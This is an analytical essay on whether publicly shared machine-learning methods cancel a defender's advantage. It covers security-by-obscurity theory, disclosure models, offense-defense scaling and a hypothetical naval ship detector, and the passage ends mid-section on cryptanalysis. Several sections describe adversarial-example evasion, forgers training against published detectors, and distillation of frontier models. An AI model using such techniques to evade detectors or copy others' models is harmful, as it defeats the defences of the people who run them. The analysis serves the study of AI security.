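# Do shared AI algorithms erode a defender's advantage? Evidence from theory, history, experiments, war and computer security

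## The claim that shared algorithms cancel an advantage

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of its methods are public. Researchers publish algorithms in enough detail for others to implement them, and universities and companies give away software toolkits with such algorithms already implemented. Many developers also release the weights of their trained models, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Armies, intelligence agencies, criminals and the people who guard against them can all start with the same algorithms, software and models.

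People who work in security have drawn an argument from this. A state that protects itself with AI may be ahead of its rivals, but if those rivals can get the same AI, the lead may be worth little, and hiding the methods may not restore it. The argument applies to any defender, meaning the party that protects a system or a country, whichever state that is. Most of its public versions happen to come from Americans thinking about China and Russia. In steps, it runs:

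1. The main methods and toolkits of machine learning are public.
2. Rivals can turn them into abilities comparable to the leader's.
3. Comparable abilities cancel the leader's advantage.
4. Knowing a defender's methods also helps an attacker defeat them.
5. So defenders need robust systems (ones that keep their accuracy when someone is trying to make them fail) and adversarial models (explicit descriptions or simulations of the attacker, for designing and testing a defence) more than they need secret algorithms.

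Each step needs a different kind of evidence. Anyone can check whether methods are public by looking at what researchers publish, though the answer changes if laboratories stop publishing. To find out whether rivals catch up, researchers can measure the time between one side reaching a level of ability and another side reaching it. The history of older secret methods also helps, because it shows how often a second party found the same thing independently. Formal models of attack and defence help show whether shared methods cancel an advantage, and so does the experience of armed forces and of computer security, where both sides have had similar tools. Laboratory experiments can settle much of step 4, since a researcher can attack the same model with and without knowledge of its internals.

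The conclusion assumes that robustness can be achieved without too great a sacrifice. The four premises do not establish this, and it is again a question for experiment. A defender can both keep its methods secret and make them robust, so the dispute is over which the defender should spend the next month working on.

### One ship detector, two navies

Suppose two navies want software that finds ships in satellite images. Navy A has worked on the problem for years, and Navy B is starting now. Both download the same toolkit, pick the same published neural network design, and train it to draw a box around each ship. The two systems then share an algorithm and a toolkit, but everything else about them can differ.

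Weights are partly shared. Each navy probably starts from an open-weight model that somebody else trained on ordinary photographs, and trains it further on pictures of ships. The final weights are private, but a spy who copies the file containing them has the detector.

Differences in training data between the navies last longer. *The AIM Initiative*, the January 2019 AI strategy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gives a similar example, in which a classifier trained on ground-level images may fail on overhead images. Navy A may have fifteen years of overhead images, including some taken in haze and in low sun, in which analysts have marked every frigate, trawler and decoy, while Navy B may have a few thousand commercial pictures of harbours on clear days. The same code will produce quite different detectors from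 these two datasets, and B cannot match A's detector cheaply, because labelling requires people who can tell a frigate from a trawler.

Computing power determines how large a model each navy can train, how quickly it can process a day's images, and whether the detector can run aboard a ship keeping radio silence. Each navy also decides how to deploy the detector, including which waters the satellites cover and when, how confident the software must be before it raises an alert, and which second sensor confirms a sighting. B can't learn any of this from the public code. Léveillé (2019), in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, thought that a military should worry more about exposing these intended uses than technical details.

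The last factor is organisation, and it may matter most. Suppose two navies have detectors that both find nine ships in ten, so they score the same on a benchmark. Navy A's analysts confirm a sighting and get it to a captain in twenty minutes, while Navy B's take two days. By then, a ship travelling at 20 knots has moved about 7 nautical miles in the first case and 960 in the second.

Even where the whole systems are equal, the word "cancel" is misleading. Before B had a detector, A could find B's ships and B could not find A's. Afterwards, A can still find B's ships as well as before, but it has lost its own concealment. That loss is severe for a fleet that relies on hiding, but may matter little to one that stays close to its own air cover.

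Sharing the code most clearly harms A in step 4. Navy B can train its own copy of the detector, spread patterned tarpaulins over a destroyer's deck, photograph it from above, and change the pattern until the copy no longer detects a ship. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. One made against a copy can also work against the original, so B may never need to see A's system.

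### Where the argument came from

The argument developed in and around the US intelligence agencies between 2017 and 2019. FCW (2017), a magazine for federal technology officials, published most of it in brief comments from the security researcher Tudor Dumitras. He said that many government systems rely on open-source machine-learning libraries, so adversaries can examine the code for weaknesses. For secrecy to work, a defender would have to prevent attackers from querying the system and from learning its training set, design, features and implementation. Attackers who lacked all of this would find it hard to craft adversarial examples. Dumitras doubted that defenders could often keep so much from attackers, and noted that attackers had already succeeded with minimal information.

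Navy A's detector runs on a closed military network, which brings it closer to his conditions than a commercial service. But B can still learn a little about what the detector recognizes each time B sends out a disguised ship and sees whether a patrol aircraft turns up.

In August 2017 ODNI paid for a two-day workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. One of its main subjects was adversarial learning, the overlap of machine learning and computer security, according to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, said that adversaries can easily extract information from a trained model. He added that companies had little economic reason to work on the problem, according to the National Academies' *Learning from Noisy,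 Adversarial Inputs*. If he was right, companies would supply the shared tools, but the government would have to develop the defences.

Officials who accepted the argument still saw their data as worth protecting. Deborah Frincke, then research director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference in November 2018 that her agency was glad to use outside algorithms, but that sharing data was harder because data is "precious", Breaking Defense reported. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory described how an attacker could use it: "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system."

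The ODNI strategy, which C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019) dates to 16 January 2019, turned this into policy. In its foreword, Susan Gordon, the second-ranking US intelligence official, wrote that the worldwide "democratization" of sensing, computing and machine analysis threatened to erode advantages that only the US agencies had held. Her office planned to adopt the best commercial AI and combine it with the agencies' own algorithms and data. It also held that fooling an AI algorithm takes considerably less effort than developing one, and wanted defences developed alongside the systems. If so, that difference in effort is a stronger reason for step 5 than rivals having the same code.

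### The workshop of December 2018

A month before the strategy appeared, the National Academies held a second workshop for ODNI in Berkeley, California, on 11 and 12 December 2018. Its tasks included discussing how to respond when an adversary manipulates the data that an intelligence system reads. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019), the record of the workshop, contains the speakers' individual opinions, which differed, and no agreed finding.

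Anthony Hoogs, of the open-source software company Kitware, gave the fullest account of how much public code has contributed to the field. He attributed the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to open-source software, particularly Caffe, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley. People generally credit graphics processors instead. Hoogs said such software lets an organisation in industry or government put a model into operation within a few months.

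His own products show how little the code depends on its subject. Kitware had built a system for six US fisheries science centres that finds and classifies fish in underwater video. Its toolkit for satellite imagery, which analysts can use to search for surface-to-air missile sites, is almost the same software. A navy could start from very similar software to build a ship detector.

Hoogs also gave the workshop good evidence that sharing algorithms does not easily make rivals equal. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to get machine learning into the field quickly, repeatedly had trouble because commercial data, such as internet video, does not look like military surveillance video, and methods that work on one do not carry over to the other. Public code moved from fish to missile sites with few changes, but abilities learned from one kind of image did not transfer to another. For step 2, this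 means that rivals who share code still have to develop the abilities they need from suitable data.

Hoogs was not convinced that machine learning brings significant new vulnerabilities for the intelligence agencies, and he denied that successful adversarial attacks prove the technology brittle. He worried more about biased users, unvetted data and the difficulty of validating results. A day earlier, Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had told the same workshop that attacks were outpacing defences, and that a model can be attacked even when the attacker cannot see inside it. The two may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. Hoogs noted that the fisheries centres' system is more robust because they collect their own images and so know where the data comes from. Unlike fish, however, an enemy navy would study the detector for weaknesses.

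Hany Farid, who then worked on detecting forged images and video at Dartmouth College, said he had begun to question his belief in publishing code and research openly, and that holding back code might be a good compromise. His concern was generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces forgeries and a second tries to tell them from real images. The first improves until the second can no longer tell the difference. A forger who has the code of a new detector can try using it as the second network, so that the detector trains the forging network to evade it. Matthew Turek, who ran a forensics programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and published its results, was less sure of the threat. He said such networks are hard to train, and his team was still investigating how easily a forger could use a detector this way.

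Farid's compromise is milder than secrecy because the method stays public and only the ready-made implementation is withheld. A competent team can still write its own, but the defender gains some time. An audience member objected even to moving toward less openness, warning that too much obscurity could leave Americans unable to see what their adversaries are doing. Casola and Ali report the remark in one sentence and give no reasons for it. The concern is presumably that a defender who reads others' published research learns which techniques attackers are likely to pick up, and would lose that information if the others stopped publishing too.

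Neither remark settles step 5. The firmest statement of it came from another National Academies workshop, on AI in computer security. David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, said there that the most important thing is for systems to be robust, according to the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*. He warned that an attacker can strike any part of a system, from the incoming data to the hardware. He also conceded that nobody had a useful measure of robustness for a whole system, which makes it hard for a defender who follows his advice to judge progress.

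### From open research to "idea fluidity"

Léveillé, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, took the argument further in October 2019 by arguing that if secrecy about algorithms gains so little, the Pentagon should publish its own. He pointed out that the top entries in AI contests score close together. In the 2017 round of ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, 29 of 38 entries scored above 95 per cent. In another contest, on fooling image classifiers, the best five of 91 entries scored between 75 and 78 per cent. He reasoned that a secret government team would be unlikely to do much better, so a rival who took the Pentagon's algorithms would gain little over what it could already find in public.

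The clustered scores are weaker evidence for this claim than they appear. Scores near the top of a scale have little room to spread, and the best five of a large field will be close together in almost any contest. Léveillé allowed that the clustering might reflect the limits of the data set. He also made an exception for a government well ahead of the public field, which is the case in dispute.

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, gave the argument its current form in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He uses the term "idea fluidity" to describe how algorithmic ideas cross borders fast and freely through open publication, open-weight releases and the movement of researchers. He contrasts this with the atom bomb. The physics of fission has been textbook knowledge for nearly a century, yet only nine states have built a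 weapon, because enriched uranium and precision machinery are scarce and other states can block access to them. AI also needs physical inputs, especially chips, but companies sell them around the world, and Dotterrer considers export controls porous. He estimates that a rival can replicate a breakthrough in months or even weeks.

Some of his evidence concerns layers other than ideas. He cites the yearly number of new AI preprints, which rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025, but that count leaves out research that companies keep secret. He also cites LLaMA, a Meta model that outside programmers adapted within weeks of its leak in March 2023, but the leak released the model's weights rather than ideas. His best case is R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek's engineers recombined techniques that had begun in Western research and, with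 limited computing power, produced a model that rivalled the best American ones.

Dotterrer argues that rivals who share ideas can remain unequal, because computing power, skilled engineers and the ability to adopt new tools quickly all stay scarce. "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen," he writes. By his figures, the United States has more than four thousand data centres and China roughly four hundred, but China has more than double the generating capacity to run them. He largely accepts steps 1 and 2 but not step 3, because he thinks the advantage moves to other layers, so he advises fielding new models faster than the other side. He does not consider an attacker who studies the defender's methods.

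### The case for guarding AI secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, disputes the first step, at least for the methods that matter most. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, he argued that the United States should protect the secrets of its AI laboratories as it protects the blueprints of the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine. He also argued that the record of open publication is misleading because the laboratories published nearly everything until about 2022, but the leading ones have since stopped publishing their advances, and almost all progress at the frontier now happens inside them.

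Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve a system. In his view, protecting weights matters more as models grow more capable, because a thief who copies them has the finished model. Algorithmic insights need protection years earlier, because they go into every later model. By his calculation, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. A lead of *t* years in algorithms is then worth a factor of 10^(0.5*t*) in computing power, which is 10 for two years and 100 for four. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, and compared the value of that lead with the effect of export controls on chips, which he thought raised Chinese costs perhaps threefold.

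He thinks such secrets can be protected. Only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, few enough for an employer to vet and monitor. Quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He answers the objection that security slows research by arguing that a country is better off giving up a tenth of its speed to keep its whole lead than working at full speed and losing every result.

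Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. Early in 1941, Walther Bothe measured the same property in Heidelberg and got it wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner holds that this doomed the project. The episode shows that withholding one number can matter a great deal, but it also depended on luck, because the secret would have been worthless if Bothe, a capable physicist, had measured correctly.

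Dotterrer and Aschenbrenner both estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. They disagree about how long the inventor keeps the gain and whether better security could make that time longer. Dotterrer writes that open-weight models trail the best models by three months. If that whole delay came from algorithms, Aschenbrenner's formula would value the lead at about 1.3 times as much computing power, whereas he hoped for 10 or 100 times. But Aschenbrenner also predicted that China would stay competitive if American laboratories failed to guard their secrets. The short lag does not refute him, because poor security would produce it just as free-flowing ideas would.

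Evidence from 2026 points to distillation, a route that neither of them treats as central. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The copyist needs access to the service but never sees the weights or the methods. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA say Chinese companies are doing this to leading American models. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities distilled from American models.

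If that is right, keeping algorithms and weights secret will not stop rivals from copying a model's abilities while its developer sells the outputs to the public. It would also weaken the claim that ideas alone closed the gap, because a rival who learns from the leader's outputs still depends on the leader. A model is harder to copy this way if its owner offers it to nobody. Navy A's ship detector, for example, has no outside customers, so Navy B would have to steal it or build its own.

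## What formal models say about attackers and defenders who share knowledge

Cryptographers faced the problem of shared methods long before machine learning. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should stay secure even when the enemy has every part of it except the key. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, roughly translate his condition as saying that the system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, put the rule as "the enemy knows the system", meaning that designers should assume the enemy will immediately learn the whole design.

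Anyone may know how a cipher works, but its key stays secret. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) describes a simple cipher that turns letters into numbers in alphabetical order. The key is the number that stands for A, and an eavesdropper can try all 26 possibilities. A modern key is a random number so long that no computer can try every possibility. Its owner can replace it in a moment if it leaks, and an eavesdropper with a nearly correct key can read nothing.

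No part of a learned model has all these properties. The weights look most like a key because they are a long list of numbers that the owner can keep secret. But replacing them means retraining and retesting the model, and an attacker can sometimes do without them, as Navy B does when it tests disguises on its own copy of the ship detector. Training data is even harder to replace, because Navy A cannot collect another fifteen years of images after a leak. A can easily change small choices, such as how confident the software must be before it raises an alert, or which of several detectors runs on a given day. These are closer to keys, but B has few possibilities to guess from.

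Kerckhoffs's rule is about what a designer should assume, and it doesn't settle whether publishing a design does harm. A navy can build a detector to withstand an enemy who knows the code and still keep the code secret as an extra obstacle. Estimating how much that secrecy helps requires a model of how both sides find weaknesses.

### Why secrecy can cancel out

Publishing a program's source code helps attackers find flaws, but it also helps the people who fix them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that these two effects are equal under ideal assumptions. He defined an open system as one whose flaws are easier to find than those of a closed system.

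His proof uses a model from reliability engineering. Testers find the most obvious flaws first. After ten minutes they might find a flaw that appears every ten minutes, and after half an hour one that appears every 42 minutes. Suppose a flaw appears at a rate of ε times per hour of random testing, and the programmers fix each flaw the first time they see it. The chance that this flaw survives *t* hours of testing is e^(−εt), so on average it still contributes ε × e^(−εt) to the program's failure rate.

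The next step is to add up all the flaws. Anderson argues that in a large, well-tested program the number of flaws with a rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε. This means that there are about as many flaws that appear once in 100 to 1,000 hours as flaws that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. With K as the constant of proportionality, the failure rate after *t* hours is

∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

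K depends on the quality of the original code, and a lower K is better. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate. Safety engineers have likewise found that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Now suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike. Each rate ε becomes ε/λ. After *t* hours of testing under these conditions, attackers find a working flaw at the rate

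∫ (ε/λ) × (K/ε) × e^(−εt/λ) dε = (1/λ) × (Kλ/t) = K/t

Secrecy slows the attackers by a factor of λ, but it also slowed the testers, so the attackers have λ times as much left to find. If λ is 5, a flaw that used to take ten minutes to find takes fifty. A program still needs 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures, though the testers remove fewer flaws in that time.

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the paper, lists the conditions the result requires. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent and identically distributed, testers must find them at random, and programmers must fix them immediately. Anderson compared his theorem to one in economics, which holds that any well-behaved auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, Britain and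 Denmark raised huge sums from selling radio spectrum while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little, because of small differences in the auction rules. He wanted the theorem to direct attention to the conditions that make real open and closed systems differ in security.

### What breaks the tie

One such condition is that the defender's own testers see everything while attackers do not. Testers then work at full speed and attackers at 1/λ of that speed, so attackers find flaws at the rate K/(λt), and the owner gets the full benefit of secrecy. Many software companies start this way, with employees who can read the source code, and later release the program to outside testers who cannot. If employees test for *a* hours and outsiders for *b* hours, by the same reasoning attackers find flaws at the rate K/(λa + b).

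Anderson thought that the outsiders' work would soon far exceed the employees', and a hypothetical example with plausible numbers supports this. If fifty employees test for 1,000 hours each, they work 50,000 hours in total. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software. At λ = 5, the employees' work is equivalent to 250,000 hours of work by outsiders, which 20,000 outside testers would complete in 12.5 hours each. Even at λ = 100, they would need only 250 hours each.

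Navy A's detector has no outside testers and its engineers see everything, so *b* is close to zero and secrecy is worth the full λ. The size of λ depends on the copy that B can build from public software. If the copy has the same weaknesses as the original, B loses little by not seeing the original, and λ is close to 1. The equivalence theorem gives A no reason to publish the code, but A may gain little by hiding it.

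The assumption that programmers fix every flaw they find is doubtful for a learned model. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code. A navy that discovers a pattern that fools its detector can add the pattern to the training data and retrain, but related patterns may still work. Anderson's reasoning extends easily to this case. Let U be the combined rate of all the flaws that nobody can fix. In a closed system, attackers then find flaws at the rate

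K/t + U/λ

Here λ cancels in the first term and remains in the second. Testing cannot reduce the unfixable part, so anything that slows attackers down is a net gain for the defender. If most weaknesses of image detectors are unfixable, their owners have a better case for secrecy than makers of ordinary software. They would also gain more from any method that makes unfixable weaknesses fixable, which is the kind of robustness recommended in step 5 of the argument.

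Anderson also gives an example in which attackers have a structural advantage. A program has a million flaws, each of which appears only once in a billion hours. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand. Anderson reports that the security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that announcing and fixing flaws may do more harm than good, since the fixed program is hardly any safer and copies that nobody has updated become trivial to attack.

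Flaws can also be related, so that finding one leads to many. For some twenty years, banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more attacks quickly followed, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective by the time he wrote. During the two quiet decades before that, no hostile outsider had shown the banks what was wrong. Navy A might have the same experience with a detector that B has never seriously tried to fool.

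### Two public detectors and a secret choice

Small, changeable choices can protect a defender if it makes them at random. Suppose Navy A has two ship detectors but can run only one at a time. Navy B has complete copies of both, including their weights, and uses them to disguise its ships. Each detector catches 20 per cent of the ships whose disguise was tailored to it and 90 per cent of all other ships. The table uses these illustrative figures to show the share of B's ships that A catches.

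| | A runs detector 1 | A runs detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B tailors its disguise to detector 1 | 20% | 90% |
| B tailors its disguise to detector 2 | 90% | 20% |

If A always runs detector 1, B tailors the disguise to detector 1 and A catches 20 per cent. If A instead picks the detector by a secret coin toss before each satellite pass, B can only guess which one A will use. A then catches (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 90) = 55 per cent, whichever disguise B chooses. The coin toss works as a one-bit key. An uneven coin does worse because B can tailor the disguise to the detector A uses more often. If A runs detector 1 on 70 per cent of passes, for example, it catches only 41 per cent. Adding detectors helps A. With *n* of them, chosen with equal probability, A catches 90 − 70/*n* per cent, which is 76 per cent for five.

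The game assumes that no disguise fools both detectors, which may well be false if A trained both on the same images. If a disguise made for one detector works equally well against the other, A again catches 20 per cent. If the second detector catches half of the ships disguised for the first, A catches 35 per cent.

It also assumes that B learns nothing about the coin. Suppose A tosses it once and keeps the same detector running for a month. B sends out a ship disguised against detector 1 and sees whether A catches it. If A does, detector 2 is probably running, so B disguises the next ship against that one; otherwise B keeps the first disguise. A catches the second ship only 30.5 per cent of the time, so it loses most of the benefit after one observed attempt. A can prevent this by tossing the coin again for every pass. But that does not help much if B can tolerate losing ships, because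 even if A catches each ship with a 55 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 83 per cent.

If A had the computing power, it could also run both detectors at once and raise an alert when either finds a ship. If the detectors make their errors independently, this catches 92 per cent of ships disguised against one of them, far more than choosing a detector by coin toss. But running both also raises more false alarms, and B can design disguises against the pair, because A's system is again predictable. Randomising makes most sense when it is hard to make a disguise that fools every detector and A cannot run them all at once.

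### How much an attacker learns from each attempt

Swire, who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, built his theory of secrecy around this kind of learning. His standard example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house, which may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. Like Navy A's coin, moving the pits unpredictably between attacks makes each attack resemble a first attack again, even if the attackers have a perfect map of the previous arrangement.

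Swire argues that the value of hiding a defence depends on whether the attacker is attacking for the first time, how much an attack teaches the attacker, and whether attackers tell each other what they learn. All three usually work against hiding defences in software. Suppose a designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve routes into a program, and each trap freezes the program for good. An intruder with one copy will probably hit a trap, but a hacker with many copies can try every route and post the safe one online. Surveillance is different because a hidden camera, unlike a trap, does not reveal itself when it works.

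Swire (2004) later turned this into a general model in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He began with two contradictory slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from soldiers. To resolve the contradiction, he asked separately how much a particular disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

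| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Different facts about the same ship detector belong in different cells. Everyone already has the published network design, so repeating it changes nothing. If A's engineers find an error in the public toolkit, reporting it fits the open-source case because outside programmers may then fix it. The hours when no satellite is overhead are clearly a military secret, because disclosing them would help B and teach A's own side nothing. A newly discovered disguise that also fools the allies' detectors belongs under information sharing, because the allies need to know about it and B must not.

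Swire concluded that secrecy suits armed forces, because they can reliably identify their own people and order them to install a better defence, while disclosure suits defenders who are numerous, unknown to one another and under no common command. By this test, secrecy suits most of A's detector. B's trial voyages are few and expensive, and a satellite works more like a hidden camera than a pit, because B cannot reliably tell whether a voyage was seen as long as A does not send an aircraft every time.

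Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, raised the objection that matters most for AI. He wrote that attackers mostly analyse a program on their own computers, where they can restart it as often as they like. The defender cannot see or limit these attempts. Swire replied that attackers do not always have such access, for instance when the program runs on somebody else's system. Both points partly apply to the detector. B cannot run A's system, but it can run its own copy as often as it likes before the first disguised ship leaves port. The ship's voyage is therefore a first attack only to the extent that A's system differs from B's copy, so A has most reason to protect the images, labels and settings that create the difference.

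It is also hard to estimate how much attackers learn. In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack warned that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions, because they will believe that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the amount is often hard to estimate. He had also warned that the open-source view assumes disclosure gives attackers little help. That assumption can fail, at least for software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of attackers, found that full public disclosure of a flaw made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did.

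### When publishing AI research helps defenders

Swire's model treats a disclosure as a single act. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that this oversimplifies, because people who favour disclosure do not want to disclose everything. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, separate the parts of a publication and ask who benefits from each. They were responding to a dispute in 2019, when the AI company OpenAI temporarily withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics used arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build the model anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to prove the point.

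Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments depended on peculiarities of software. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw entirely, and computers install it over the internet. Physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only simple remedy was to stop using master keys. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

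They list the factors that determine where a publication falls on this scale. The table applies the main ones to a proposal that Navy A publish its training code and detector design.

| Factor | Navy A's detector |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Mostly yes for the basic design, less so for A's own improvements |
| Can attackers understand and use it? | B's engineers can, but they still need images and computers |
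| Can attackers turn defensive knowledge to their own use? | Yes, by testing disguises against the detector |
| Do defenders need the publication to get the knowledge? | A does not; its allies may |
| Will more people work on a remedy? | Probably, since academics like to break and repair published models |
| Does an effective remedy exist? | Uncertain |
| Is the remedy cheap to spread? | Yes, since A controls every copy |

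Attackers gain most when they can use the published knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers are in this zone depends on what is published. A strong research insight helps capable rivals who had just missed it. Code helps less capable ones, because experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Navy B can write its own code, so Navy A would give away much more by releasing its weights, which were learned from fifteen years of labelled images, than by releasing its code.

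Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices. This reason does not apply to the ship detector, which a single owner can retrain from one place.

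A second reason does apply, which is that attackers may be able to use a public detector to discard the fakes it would catch. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for those articles. When they discarded the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless they also trained the detector on many of the remaining articles. Farid had feared something similar for the detection of forged images. The Grover result suggests that this filtering helps attackers, but that a defender who keeps retraining can recover some of the loss.

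Researchers often justify a risky publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore this argument and ask which policy they would like the whole field to follow. This advice suits a research community, whose members can agree on common rules, better than a navy. Navy A cannot make foreign laboratories follow its policy, and if one of them is going to publish next month anyway, A gains only a month by staying silent. The framework also doesn't weight its factors, so two people can fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether to publish.

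### What happens when both sides search harder

So far the effort on each side has been fixed. Shared AI tools may change that, because they let attackers and defenders alike search for weaknesses much faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what follows when both sides increase their effort together. In their model of software flaws, a system contains N flaws, and the attacker and the defender find A and D of them respectively, up to a maximum of N. Each side's discoveries are a random selection, independent of the other's. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average their number is

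A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it at random with equal effort. If each finds two flaws, the attacker has on average 1.6 that the defender missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if both find all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because two small random selections rarely overlap, and later helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws.

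Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where small armies leave gaps in a long front and large ones fill it. They name four conditions that together produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

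Missile attacks on a warship probably break the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target and the ship fires two at each incoming missile. Then 4 per cent of the missiles get through, which is an average of 0.4 when the enemy fires ten and 4 when it fires a hundred. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Adding missiles on both sides therefore keeps favouring the attacker.

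The ship detector could follow either pattern. If there are a million unrelated disguises and each navy tests a thousand, B has about 999 that A has not seen, and more testing by both sides keeps helping B for a very long time. But a detector trained on one disguise may also learn to recognize ships under similar ones. If the million disguises fall into a hundred families and each side works through eighty, B has about sixteen families that A has not covered. B's options are limited further because sailors must be able to spread the disguise over a deck, and it must still work in rain and from a different angle. To tell which pattern it faces, Navy A would need to know how well training on one disguise carries over to others.

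This simple model covers a single round and assumes that no new flaws appear. In practice, programmers introduce flaws all the time, and every retraining may create new weaknesses in a detector. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They expect automated flaw-finding to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

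The model assumes that the two sides search independently, but sides that share an algorithm may not. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than human experts do, and that this overlap favours the defender. In the system with ten flaws, if the attacker and defender each find five at random, the attacker is left with 2.5 on average. If they use the same tool and it finds the same five for both, the attacker is left with none, provided that the defender searches at least as hard and makes its repairs before the attack. This is an exception to step 3 of the argument, because the defender gains from having the attacker's tools. Navy A could gain in this way by running the public software for designing disguises against its own detector before B does. It would have an advantage because it can test the original detector, while B has only a copy.

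## How long secret methods lasted in codebreaking, radar and stealth

Hiding a method helps its owner only until somebody else finds it. No formal model can predict how long that takes, but the lifespans of older secrets give a rough idea. Some ended in rediscovery, when a second party independently found the same method. How much this hurt the first party depended largely on how it had used the time before then.

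### Two discoveries that agencies kept to themselves

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers that scramble data in repeated rounds. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares the two results in each pair. An ideal cipher would make every difference between the results equally likely, but a weak one produces some differences too often, and the attacker can work out parts of the key from their frequencies.

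Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented this method in 1990. It worked very well against several ciphers, including FEAL, which Japanese designers had published three years earlier, but badly against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed and the US government had adopted in 1977. Their best attack on the full DES, from 1992, needed the encryptions of 2^47 (about 140 trillion) chosen messages. They noticed that small changes to the tables inside DES made it much easier to break.

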